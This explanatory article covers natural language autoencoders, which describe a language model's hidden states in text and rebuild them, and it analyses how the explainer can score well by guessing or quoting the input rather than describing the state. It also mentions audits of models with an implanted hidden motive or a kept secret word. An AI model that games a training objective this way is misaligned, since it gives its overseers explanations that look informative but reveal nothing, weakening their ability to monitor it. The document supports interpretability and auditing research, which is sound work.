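# Making explanations of a model's hidden states say more than the input already shows: limits on the reconstructor and on the message

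## How a hidden state is explained by describing it and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that describes the internal state of a third language model in words. The first model takes a list of numbers from inside the third and writes a short text. The second takes only that text and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for a close match, on the reasoning that if another model can recover the numbers from the text, the text must hold a good part of what they encode.

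Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models. Many interpretability tools produce results that a specialist has to decode, whereas an NLA produces paragraphs. The fullest account of the method is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), by a team at Anthropic. It describes the design and reports how the team used it to audit the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

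### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers usually several thousand long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment for every position and adds it to the vector already there. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to assign a probability to every possible next token.

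An activation, or hidden state, is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A 1,000-token text passing through a 60-layer model yields 60,000 activations. In the models discussed here, a position can't use information from later positions, so the activation at the tenth token depends on the first ten tokens and none after them. Running the same model on the same text gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware.

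Individual entries in the vector rarely mean anything to a person, but directions can. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article on a related interpretability method, information about a concept often behaves approximately like a direction in activation space, and researchers can strengthen or suppress the concept by adding or removing the right vector. They still need a way to find out which concepts a given activation holds when they don't know in advance what to look for.

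### The two models

The target model is the language model whose activations the researchers want to explain. The input, or context, is the text it had processed when they took the activation. The explainer turns the activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these two the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes all three as copies of one model, with the target frozen and the other two modified by training.

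The explainer has the same architecture as the target model, so it takes tokens as input, and an activation is not a token. The explainer's fixed prompt therefore contains a special placeholder token, along with instructions to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. The activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, the vector that would normally represent that token before the first layer. The explainer then generates its text token by token, sampling each one from its own probabilities. It receives only the activation and the fixed prompt, not the target model's input.

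An activation from deep inside a model can differ greatly in length from an embedding, so the team multiplies it by a constant before inserting it. In the NLAs they trained for openly available models, this constant is well above the length of a typical embedding. They found that setting it near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer works reasonably well. They suspect that a large vector passes through the explainer's early layers mostly unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use it, but they have not studied this carefully. In informal experiments, applying a learned transformation before insertion performed slightly better, and they weakly recommend it.

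The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, cut off after layer *l*, the layer that supplied the activation. It receives the explanation in a short fixed prompt that presents it as a summary of a text. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus addition of a constant vector) then turns the layer *l* vector at the last token into the rebuilt activation. Layer *l* is a natural place to cut because the copy already produces vectors of about the right kind at that depth.

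Researchers choose which layer to explain. For their main evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from two-thirds of the way through each target model. The choice of layer can affect what the explanations reveal. In a test on a model with an implanted hidden motive, an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint produced explanations that named the motive, while NLAs for a later layer produced explanations that mentioned only particular habits that followed from it.

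### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Write *h* for an activation, *z* for an explanation that the explainer samples when given *h*, and R(*z*) for the activation that the reconstructor builds from *z*. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

E is the average over activations from a large body of text and over the explanations that the explainer samples for them. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. The team first rescales every activation to length 1 for stability, so any information in the original length is lost. The formula has no term for whether an explanation is readable or true.

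A raw squared distance is hard to interpret, and the usual remedy is to compare it with the error of a very lazy guess. If h̄ is the average activation, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that outputs the average activation every time scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose a toy model has only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the denominator of the FVE is 0.5. If the reconstructor turns the first explanation into (0.8, 0.2) and the second into (0.3, 0.7), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.18, which average 0.13. The FVE is then 1 − 0.13/0.5 = 0.74. If the reconstructor instead swapped the two activations, each squared error would be 2 and the FVE would be 1 − 2/0.5 = −3. A score below zero means that the reconstructions are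 worse than guessing the average every time, which requires no explanation.

FVE is a stricter measure than cosine similarity, which measures agreement in direction and equals 1 for identical directions. With activations of length 1, the denominator in FVE is 1 minus the squared length of the average activation. When the activations at a layer have a lot in common, this denominator is small, so even a modest error lowers FVE a lot. For example, if the squared length of the average is 0.6, guessing the average every time gives a mean cosine similarity of about 0.77 but an FVE of 0. Comparing two systems therefore requires knowing which measure each team reports.

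FVE also doesn't measure how much of an explanation is true. A score of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the squared error of the lazy guess remains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat over training while FVE rose.

### Training in two stages

Joint training from plain copies of the target model was unstable. A newly copied explainer has never received a layer-*l* activation in place of an embedding, so it outputs nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start, a round of supervised fine-tuning in which both models learn from ready-made examples.

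To make the examples, the researchers cut snippets of ordinary text at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each snippet up to the cut. The prompt asked for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next, in at most 150 to 200 words, with the last feature describing the very end of the text. One snippet of Korean history broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude wrote that the dynasty's name had to be completed, that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow, and that the style was that of a formal chronicle. The explainer learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. After this training, the pair typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

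Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone, without access to the activation. They are informed guesses about what a model might compute from the text, so the explainer first learns to describe the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure introduces unknown biases, which they tried to reduce by using mostly ordinary documents and few chat transcripts. The explainer keeps the style of the summaries, short paragraphs under topic headings, through the rest of training.

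In the second stage, the two models train together on the loss itself. Each step draws a batch of activations, samples explanations for them and updates both models in parallel. The reconstructor takes one gradient step to reduce the squared error in a regression from the explanations to the original activations.

The explainer has to be trained differently because its parameters affect the loss only through the words it samples, and a gradient cannot flow back through random sampling in the ordinary way. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. The reward for an explanation is the negative of its reconstruction error, and they treat the reconstructor as a fixed scorer within the step.

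For the open models, the team used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several explanations of the same activation and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, GRPO makes the last more probable and the first less probable, regardless of the errors on other activations.

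Training also subtracts a KL penalty from the explainer's reward. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the explainer's word probabilities are from those of a reference model, commonly the explainer before reinforcement learning. Together with the warm start, the penalty helps keep the explanations in readable language.

A smaller modification is to take the logarithm of the reconstruction error before turning it into a reward. The researchers introduced this after experiments on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, in which a few unusually long activations produced very large errors. Rescaling every activation to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal tests without the logarithm, training converged more slowly but the writing was markedly better at the same FVE, so a new project might reasonably leave the logarithm out.

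The NLAs evaluated in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of steps. On Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 GPUs.

In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The explanation of this activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the target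 model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

That is decent evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using, although the intervention succeeded only about half the time and may have worked partly by making the word "mouse" more likely in general. The same explanation also contained a quotation about wearing a white jacket that was not in the input.

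### Earlier and parallel work

Several people arrived at this design separately. In 2023, AI safety researchers Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture called the Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente devised Anthropic's version while in the company's fellows programme, and Roger contributed advice and ideas early in the project. Kantamneni, another of the paper's lead authors, also credited the Consistency Lens in an online discussion. Slava Chalnev developed Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of while preparing their manuscript. They describe a nearly identical method, with an explainer and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and then reinforcement learning for reconstruction under a KL penalty.

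The name Chalnev chose refers to an older line of work. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* presents models that take an activation and a question about it, then answer in ordinary language. Researchers train them on questions whose answers they already know, for instance because they wrote the instruction that the target model was following. An NLA doesn't need known answers, because each activation is its own training target. The closest precedent that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite for turning text back into an activation is HyperSteer, which converts a written request into a vector for steering a model's behaviour.

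A sparse autoencoder, a more established method for analysing activations, also compresses an activation into a narrow message and rebuilds the activation from it. The message is a short list of learned features and their strengths, drawn from a dictionary that may contain millions of features. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that fixes the number of features active at one time. To rebuild the activation, the sparse autoencoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most. The research group EleutherAI uses language models for this, and estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300. An NLA needs no separate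 labelling step and can express anything that fits into a few hundred words. But its reconstructor is a large part of a language model, and can do far more with a message than add up directions.

### An activation and the text behind it

Anyone who has the input and a copy of the target model can compute the activation exactly, without an explanation. A person with only the input can already see the topic, the language, the style and most of what Claude's warm-start summaries contained. An explainer that repeats or guesses the input may therefore score well without giving that person any new information.

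But the activation can also hold results that the model has worked out and that don't appear in the text. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of (3 + 4) × 2. The natural way to compute it produces a seven, which is in neither the question nor the answer but should be present in the activations along the way. A reader could work out the seven, because it follows from the input like everything else in the activation, but couldn't tell from the input whether the model had computed it by the layer and token the activation comes from or had taken some other route. This raises the questions of what an explanation should include for a reader who already has the input, and how training can reward the explainer for including it.

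## Why repeating the input earns a high score

Training rewards the explainer for any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, and the most obvious such text is the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the term "input inversion" for reproducing the input instead of describing the activation. In practice, explainers more often make a roughly correct guess at the input, which is a less exact form of inversion.

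### The argument from the optimum

The target model up to layer *l* is a function *f* that maps the input *x* to the hidden state *h* = *f*(*x*). The reconstructor R starts out as a copy of *f*. If the explainer's message *z* is the input itself and R still computes *f*, then R(*z*) = *f*(*x*) = *h* and the error is zero. The error is a squared distance, which can't be negative, so no description of the activation, however insightful, can score better than a copy of the input.

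A short forum post raises the question of why the analytical optimum, the solution that training would reach if nothing got in its way, would be anything other than repeating the input. The explainer needs a text that produces the vector, and the input already does. The reconstructor can then recover the vector by running the model on that text. The post adds the condition that the two models must be about as capable as the target model, and that different models must interpret the same text similarly. Current NLAs meet that condition from the start because both models are copies of the target.

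In practice, a copy of the input doesn't quite bring the error to zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reconstructor's output from the last token of a fixed prompt, slightly after the explanation ends, so the reconstructor has to learn to carry the vector forward to that token. The larger obstacle to copying is that the explainer isn't given the input and has to recover it from a single vector. But it doesn't need the exact words, because any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state earns a similar score.

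An explainer that copies the input also doesn't need to mention what a reader would most like to know. Suppose the input is again the sum (3 + 4) × 2 and the activation holds a seven. The explainer could write that the model has added three and four and now has seven. Or it could write "(3 + 4) × 2", and the reconstructor, being a copy of the model, would compute the seven on the way to layer *l*. The second text is shorter and lets the reconstructor restore whatever else the sum put into the activation.

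### Chalnev's results on Qwen3-8B

Slava Chalnev ran into this problem with an early system of this kind, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The system used activations from layer 18, the middle of the open model Qwen3-8B. The explainer and the reconstructor were both fine-tuned from that same model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. After a warm-up on about 50,000 examples, Chalnev trained the pair for 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four candidate descriptions per activation, each limited to 128 tokens. The reward was cosine similarity.

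The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. Chalnev then tested whether a description was specific enough to identify its own activation. The explainer described each of 1,000 activations, the reconstructor turned each description back into a vector, and Chalnev checked which of the 1,000 originals was nearest to that vector. The nearest original was the correct one in 95.7 per cent of cases, and the correct one was among the nearest five in 99.1 per cent.

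Chalnev read this result mostly as confirmation that the loop from activation to text and back was working. To single out one activation among 1,000, a description only has to differ from the other 999 descriptions in a way that the reconstructor can use, even if it is false or isn't about the activation at all. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the result as the earliest evidence that training for reconstruction can produce text that identifies activations without describing them.

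The descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. One test passage was a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob. At the word "She", the explainer described a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. It often kept the structure of the situation like this but swapped the people and objects. At most tokens it picked up only the words just before, while at full stops it often produced something closer to a summary of the sentence. Chalnev objected that whatever the descriptions conveyed about the activation was also in the prompt.

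Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries to answer one yes-or-no question fixed in advance. GPT-5 read the descriptions and answered the same question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the activation at the last token and then for the average over all tokens.

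| Question | Probe, last token | Description, last token | Probe, average | Description, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 70.8 |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.2 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 63.4 |
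| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 | 99.2 | 54.8 |

The last row is close to chance. Chalnev suspected that training only on English was the cause, and a second version trained on several languages reached 78.5 and 85.5 per cent. But all of these properties are visible in the input, so an explainer that guessed the text accurately would have answered well. The table measures how accurate the guesses were, but it can't show whether any description contained something that wasn't in the input.

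Arithmetic comes closer to testing that, because the answer isn't written in the question. Chalnev gave the model expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation at the final space, with 50 problems at each level of difficulty. The explainer gave the exact answer in 46 per cent of problems with one-digit answers and in none of those with two or three digits. Its description included the answer's first digit in 52, 52 and 24 per cent of problems with one-, two- and three-digit answers respectively. Some of these matches are probably luck, since the explainer mostly produced numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem was.

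To check whether the model had worked out the answer by layer 18, Chalnev trained a linear probe at the same position. The probe got the first digit right on every problem with a two-digit answer. Chalnev doesn't say whether those problems were new to the probe, which could have memorized them because there are so few small products. If the result holds, the activation contained at least part of the answer, the explainer left it out, and the reconstruction still scored about 0.8.

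The reconstruction objective may not be the only cause. Chalnev's warm-up included predicting the tokens around an activation, so the explainer had practised guessing the text before the main training began. Chalnev suspected that this starting point matters a great deal. On this account, the reconstructor learns to work from whatever the explainer first produces, whether descriptions or guesses at the text, and training then reinforces that behaviour in both models.

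### The same failure without a reconstructor

Chalnev took the idea for the arithmetic test from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which reports a related problem in activation oracles, the models that answer questions about an activation. A later version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, calls the problem text inversion. The oracle paraphrases text that it can recover from around the activation, and this is mistaken for a reading of the model's deeper state. Oracles are not trained with a reconstructor, but about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples ask for words before or after a given position.

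In one test, the researchers took cases where an oracle had correctly explained why a model was about to backtrack, and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason. They did not change the tokens whose hidden states the oracle read. The oracle changed its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all eight the new answer restated a keyword from just before those tokens.

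A second test used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which could appear whether or not a puzzle was missing necessary information. For 53 of them, the oracle's verdict was the same on complete and incomplete puzzles.

When the researchers nudged a model very slightly towards the concept of a pirate, by adding a vector to its activations, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing. So an oracle that mostly paraphrases nearby text can still respond to something else in the activations, but it's hard for a reader to tell which it is doing.

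### An NLA trained only to quote

If guessing the text is as good a strategy as the argument suggests, an NLA that does nothing else should score well. Only a quick experiment has tested this. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post that tested how much an NLA depends on its warm-start summaries, provides the background. Its control, an ordinary NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B trained on 20,000 documents, reached an FVE of 0.70.

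A comment on the post then reported two further NLAs, a baseline and one trained during its warm start to quote the last 64 tokens of the input. After the warm start, the second NLA's reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the true 64 tokens. However, its explainer was very bad at producing those tokens. When the reconstructor was given the explainer's attempts instead, FVE was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the baseline.

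Reinforcement learning closed the gap, and the quoting NLA ended at 0.67, which the comment calls indistinguishable from the baseline. The comment does not explain why this is lower than the earlier 0.70.

The explainer's outputs imitated the input and did not describe it. For a text about a web development company warning a public broadcaster that another firm was cheating it, the explainer wrote about how hard it is to find a good web developer. This passage ended on the same token as the input but got the details wrong. For a passage from Aristophanes on learning from one's enemies, it wrote solemn prose about friendship that ended with the passage's final phrase. For a page on paleo recipes, it wrote another page on paleo recipes that broke off at the same fragment of a word.

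This was a single informal run on a fairly small model, and the person who did it said they had little confidence in the details. If the result holds up, FVE doesn't distinguish an explainer that describes from one that makes up similar text. The run also suggests why explainers don't copy more. True quotation scored 0.81 and the best imitation 0.67, so more exact copying could still have raised the score, but the explainer couldn't read 64 tokens out of one vector.

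### What happens when copying becomes easier

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for ways to give the explainer more information and unintentionally made repeating the input easier. In their baseline for Qwen3-8B, the explainer received one activation from layer 24 and the reconstructor rebuilt it, as usual. In a variant, which they trained from two random seeds, the explainer received the activations at 12 consecutive positions, but the reconstructor still had to rebuild only the last.

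The baseline's explanations quoted an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens from the text. When the explainer was given activations from 12 positions, the average rose to 11.2, nearly the whole stretch. Presumably each activation strongly encodes its own token, so the explainer can recover most of the text from 12 in a row.

Bazzani and Mossing then tested how high a score such a quotation could earn. They trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on documents it hadn't seen. The 12-position NLA reached about 0.8, so 12 tokens that any reader could look up were enough for about four fifths of its score.

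An FVE of 0.6 or 0.7 proves little on its own, since a reconstructor trained only on raw text scored 0.64. That score doesn't show that four fifths of the NLA's score came from quotation, because the NLA's reconstructor was trained on whole explanations instead.

### How serious the problem is today

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw partial inversion in their NLAs, with explanations sometimes quoting whole sentences from the input. They don't think inversion dominates, and they note that full inversion is impossible in their set-up because the explanation is shorter than the contexts they train on. They suggest that, with so few tokens available, describing some of the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than further quotation would. They acknowledge that harder training could still make inversion a problem.

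An explanation is too short to hold the whole input, but the explainer doesn't need all of it to score well. The last dozen tokens easily fit in any explanation.

Their better evidence is that some explanations contain information that could not have been copied from the input. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where it answered in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian before any plausible hint of it, such as the word "vodka", appeared in the text. The team looked at five transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The team later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language, which would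 explain this behavior.

A case like this shows that an NLA can report more than the input shows, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. The team's quantitative tests don't settle that question either because, as the team notes, a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of them.

Bazzani and Mossing call verbatim repetition a degenerate solution of the training objective, but they don't regard copying as a major issue at present because the 12-position NLA did about as well as the baseline on most of their evaluations, and better on one. The most persuasive evaluation uses models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. The word isn't in the prompt, so quoting the prompt can't reveal it. The 12-position NLA revealed the word less often than the baseline early in training, but by the end there was no clear difference, so heavy quotation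 apparently didn't keep it from revealing the word.

The evaluation on which it did better is poor evidence that copying does no harm, because copying may have raised the score. The task was to date prose written between 1700 and 1920, and Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the period from the explanations. Opus 4.8 is good at dating such prose from the text alone, so a few longer quotations might have been all the help it needed. Its instructions included a rule about quotations, which may have limited the effect.

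### Treating the guessed inputs as the explanation

*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) instead uses inversion as a method for explaining activations. It generates many inputs that would produce an activation similar to the original, then looks at what those inputs have in common. In the paper's example, the original input is "John is a doctor." If "Mary is a doctor." and "Alice is a doctor." produce nearly the same activation, while "John hates apples." produces a distant one, then the original activation probably holds the profession and not the name.

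Formally, they give each possible input *x* a probability that depends on how close its activation *f*(*x*) lies to the activation *h* under study:

P(*x*; *h*) ∝ k(d(*f*(*x*), *h*) / ε)

Here d is a distance between activations, k is a function that decreases as that distance grows, and ε sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. To test whether the activation holds some feature, such as the profession, they measure how often the sampled inputs share that feature with the original input. The feature consistency rate is this frequency averaged over many original inputs.

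Random inputs almost never produce an activation close to a given one, so Luo and colleagues trained a generator to propose good candidates. When they trained it on exact pairs of activations and inputs, it tended to memorize which input belonged to which activation, so they added random noise to the activations to stop it from copying. A single perfect copy of the input wouldn't have helped them, because it can't show which parts of the input the activation has kept and which it has lost.

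The results go beyond what a reader could get from the input. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B saw a few examples of translation in its prompt, followed by a new word to translate. The generator used the outputs of the model's attention layers, which move information between positions. It could recover the kind of translation from about layer 13 onward, but the word only from about layer 16. Anyone who reads the prompt can see both facts, but not at which layers the model brings each of them to the final position.

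This gives a use for guesses like Chalnev's example of Sarah and her marbles. Comparing that guess with the real text suggests that the activation held "a girl gives counted objects to someone" but had lost the name and the apples. Several guesses together might even reveal an intermediate result. For example, if the samples for (3 + 4) × 2 included (5 + 2) × 2 and (6 + 1) × 2, a reader could infer the intermediate result of 7.

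But a wrong guess may also mean that the explainer failed to read something in the hidden state, as Chalnev's arithmetic test suggests it did. Luo and colleagues guard against this by running each proposed input through the target model and measuring how close the resulting activation is to the target. In a test on the small model GPT-2, their generator's proposals missed the target region 3.5 per cent of the time on average, and 31.7 per cent of the time for the hardest component.

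Their method also has a much narrower range than an NLA. They train the generator on one family of inputs at a time, such as translation prompts, and it works reliably only on inputs of a few dozen tokens. Someone still has to come up with the feature to test.

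## Measuring what an explanation adds for a reader that already has the input

To tell a useful explanation from a guess at the input, a builder needs to measure how much the explanation adds for a reader that already has the input. A useful measure must account for what the reader can compute, because conditional mutual information, the obvious candidate from information theory, is zero for every possible explanation.

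### Why the standard measure gives zero

Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A choice between two equally likely possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 16 has an entropy of 4 bits. Write H(h) for the uncertainty about the activation h before anyone reads the explanation z, and H(h | z) for the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

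I(h; z) = H(h) − H(h | z)

If h could be any of 16 equally likely activations and the explanation narrows them down to 4, the uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

A copy of the input would do very well on this measure, because it pins down the activation completely. Conditional mutual information removes that advantage by assuming that the reader knows the input x from the start:

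I(h; z | x) = H(h | x) − H(h | x, z)

Now copying earns nothing. Unfortunately, neither does anything else. The activation is a fixed function of the input, h = f(x), and the rest takes two lines:

H(h | x) = 0 because x determines h, and H(h | x, z) = 0 because extra knowledge can't raise uncertainty.

I(h; z | x) = 0 − 0 = 0.

Nothing here depends on z. A careful account of the model's reasoning and a random string of letters both add 0 bits.

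The result holds even for models that other researchers trained to keep a secret word. That training stored the word in the model's weights, so it is part of f. The entropies above assume a reader who makes the best possible use of x, including running f on it. An explanation that reveals the word therefore adds 0 bits, although an auditor would learn exactly what they wanted to know.

In one test, Bazzani and Mossing added a vector for one of 58 concepts to the activations of Qwen3-8B while it processed ordinary documents. If the experimenter picks the concept at random, the document no longer determines the activation, so an explanation that names the concept can add at most log₂ 58, or about 5.9 bits. In normal use nobody alters the activations, so an explanation still adds zero bits.

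That leaves two ways to define "new information". One is to show the reader only part of the input, say the last 12 tokens. Many texts end in the same 12 tokens but lead to different activations, so an explanation can still reduce the reader's uncertainty. But an explainer can do this by quoting or guessing the earlier tokens, which is input inversion again, on a different stretch of text. The other way is to show the reader the whole input but choose a reader that can't compute the activation from it. Conditional mutual information doesn't cover this case because it ignores limits on what a reader can compute.

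Researchers who train probes on activations have already debated this problem. According to *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), Pimentel and colleagues observed that a model's representation of a sentence can't hold more information about any property than the sentence itself, and concluded that probing was not a meaningful exercise. Hewitt and colleagues disagreed, arguing that probing never aimed to estimate mutual information. They point out that replacing every distinct sentence with its own arbitrary number would also preserve all the mutual information, but the numbers would be less useful than a good representation.

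### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's standard theory, these messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans from them.

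To define usable information, they first fix a set V of functions that the reader may use to make predictions. The set might contain all linear functions, or all the functions that a certain neural network can compute. Each function takes some evidence X and assigns a probability to every possible value of the thing to predict, Y. The penalty for a prediction is −log of the probability it gave to the true value, so a confident and correct prediction costs little. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any function in V achieves when it has the evidence, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. The usable information, which they call V-information, is the improvement:

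I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The definition also requires that the reader always be free to ignore the evidence. Evidence therefore never makes the best available prediction worse, so usable information can't be negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

For any smaller V, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, because the plain text was already recoverable, but it adds much usable information for a reader who couldn't have decrypted it. Similarly, most of what a language model does between its first layer and layer *l* is derive things from the text that a simpler reader couldn't.

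FVE measures usable information. Suppose the reader predicts an activation h with a bell curve of fixed width centered on its best guess ĥ. With the width that Xu and colleagues choose, the penalty −log p(h) equals the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract the reader's average penalty with the explanation from its average penalty without it. This leaves the mean squared error of always guessing the average minus that of the reader's best guesses, which is the FVE multiplied by the total variance of the activations. Xu and colleagues state this for readers limited to linear functions, but the algebra is the same for a reconstructor, provided it can also ignore the explanation and output the average. A reported FVE therefore estimates the information that one particular reader can use, and may underestimate it if training didn't find the best function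 the reconstructor could compute.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate accurately for long vectors of real numbers. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when usable information is estimated from a sample. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the functions in V, so measuring with a simple reader needs less data. In their experiments with neural networks as readers, usable information identified which variables depend on which better than approximations of Shannon information did, including in networks of genes that regulate one another.

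### Giving credit only for what the baseline lacks

The conditional version follows the same pattern as before. If the reader already has a baseline B, then the usable information that Z adds is

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z)

Both terms include B. Hewitt and colleagues introduced this quantity and a way to estimate it called conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation, train another on the baseline and the representation together, and take the difference between their scores. A common shortcut, which they call baselined probing, is to train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the representation alone, then compare their scores.

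The shortcut can be badly misleading. Suppose a representation records a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the word alone, and the comparison would suggest that the representation adds nothing. But a probe given both could identify the part of speech even when the word is ambiguous.

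Hewitt and colleagues tested both methods on RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers. The task was to predict a word's part of speech, and the baseline was the word's embedding, which doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence. The table shows how many bits each method attributes to a layer, calculated from the penalties they report.

| Layer | Baselined probing | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
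| 2 | 0.217 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

With the shortcut, information about part of speech seems to fall by about a fifth between layers 2 and 12. When the probe also has the word, the amount hardly changes between these layers. The later layers lose some of the information available from the word itself but keep what comes from the surrounding sentence.

If an explanation states only what the model has inferred and leaves out everything visible in the input, a reconstructor will recover the activation poorly from the explanation alone. The explanation could therefore be undervalued unless the reconstructor also has the input.

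Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, bring the conditional measure to written explanations, which makes theirs the closest precedent for scoring an NLA. They study rationales, short texts that justify an answer to a question. One question in their data asks where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, and the answer is "refrigerator". A rationale that reads "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" makes the answer easy to predict but gives no reason for it. They use a sentence of just this kind, which combines the question with the answer, as the baseline b. One copy of the language model T5 Large learns to predict the answer y from b alone, and another learns to predict it from b and the rationale r. The score of a rationale is

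REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

The score is positive if the rationale made the answer more probable than the empty restatement did, and negative if it made the answer less probable. The empty restatement is a stricter baseline than the input alone because it also contains the answer.

On a set of common-sense questions, the empty restatements scored low on REV, as intended, but quite high on two earlier measures that compare a model's accuracy with and without the rationale. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human judges, while the earlier measures swapped the bottom two.

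The choice of baseline matters a lot. Human-written rationales averaged 0.79 on the common-sense questions but only 0.08 on a set where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to the rationales, because most of them follow a template such as "A implies B" and contain no reasoning. The baseline may also contribute. For that task it reads something like "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", which already makes the answer plain, so even a good rationale could add little.

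REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. Chen and colleagues used it to score the reasoning that two large models wrote before answering. GPT-3's reasoning averaged 0.92 and LaMDA's averaged 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77 per cent of the questions right and LaMDA 59 per cent. Reasoning scored about the same whether it led to a correct or a wrong answer.

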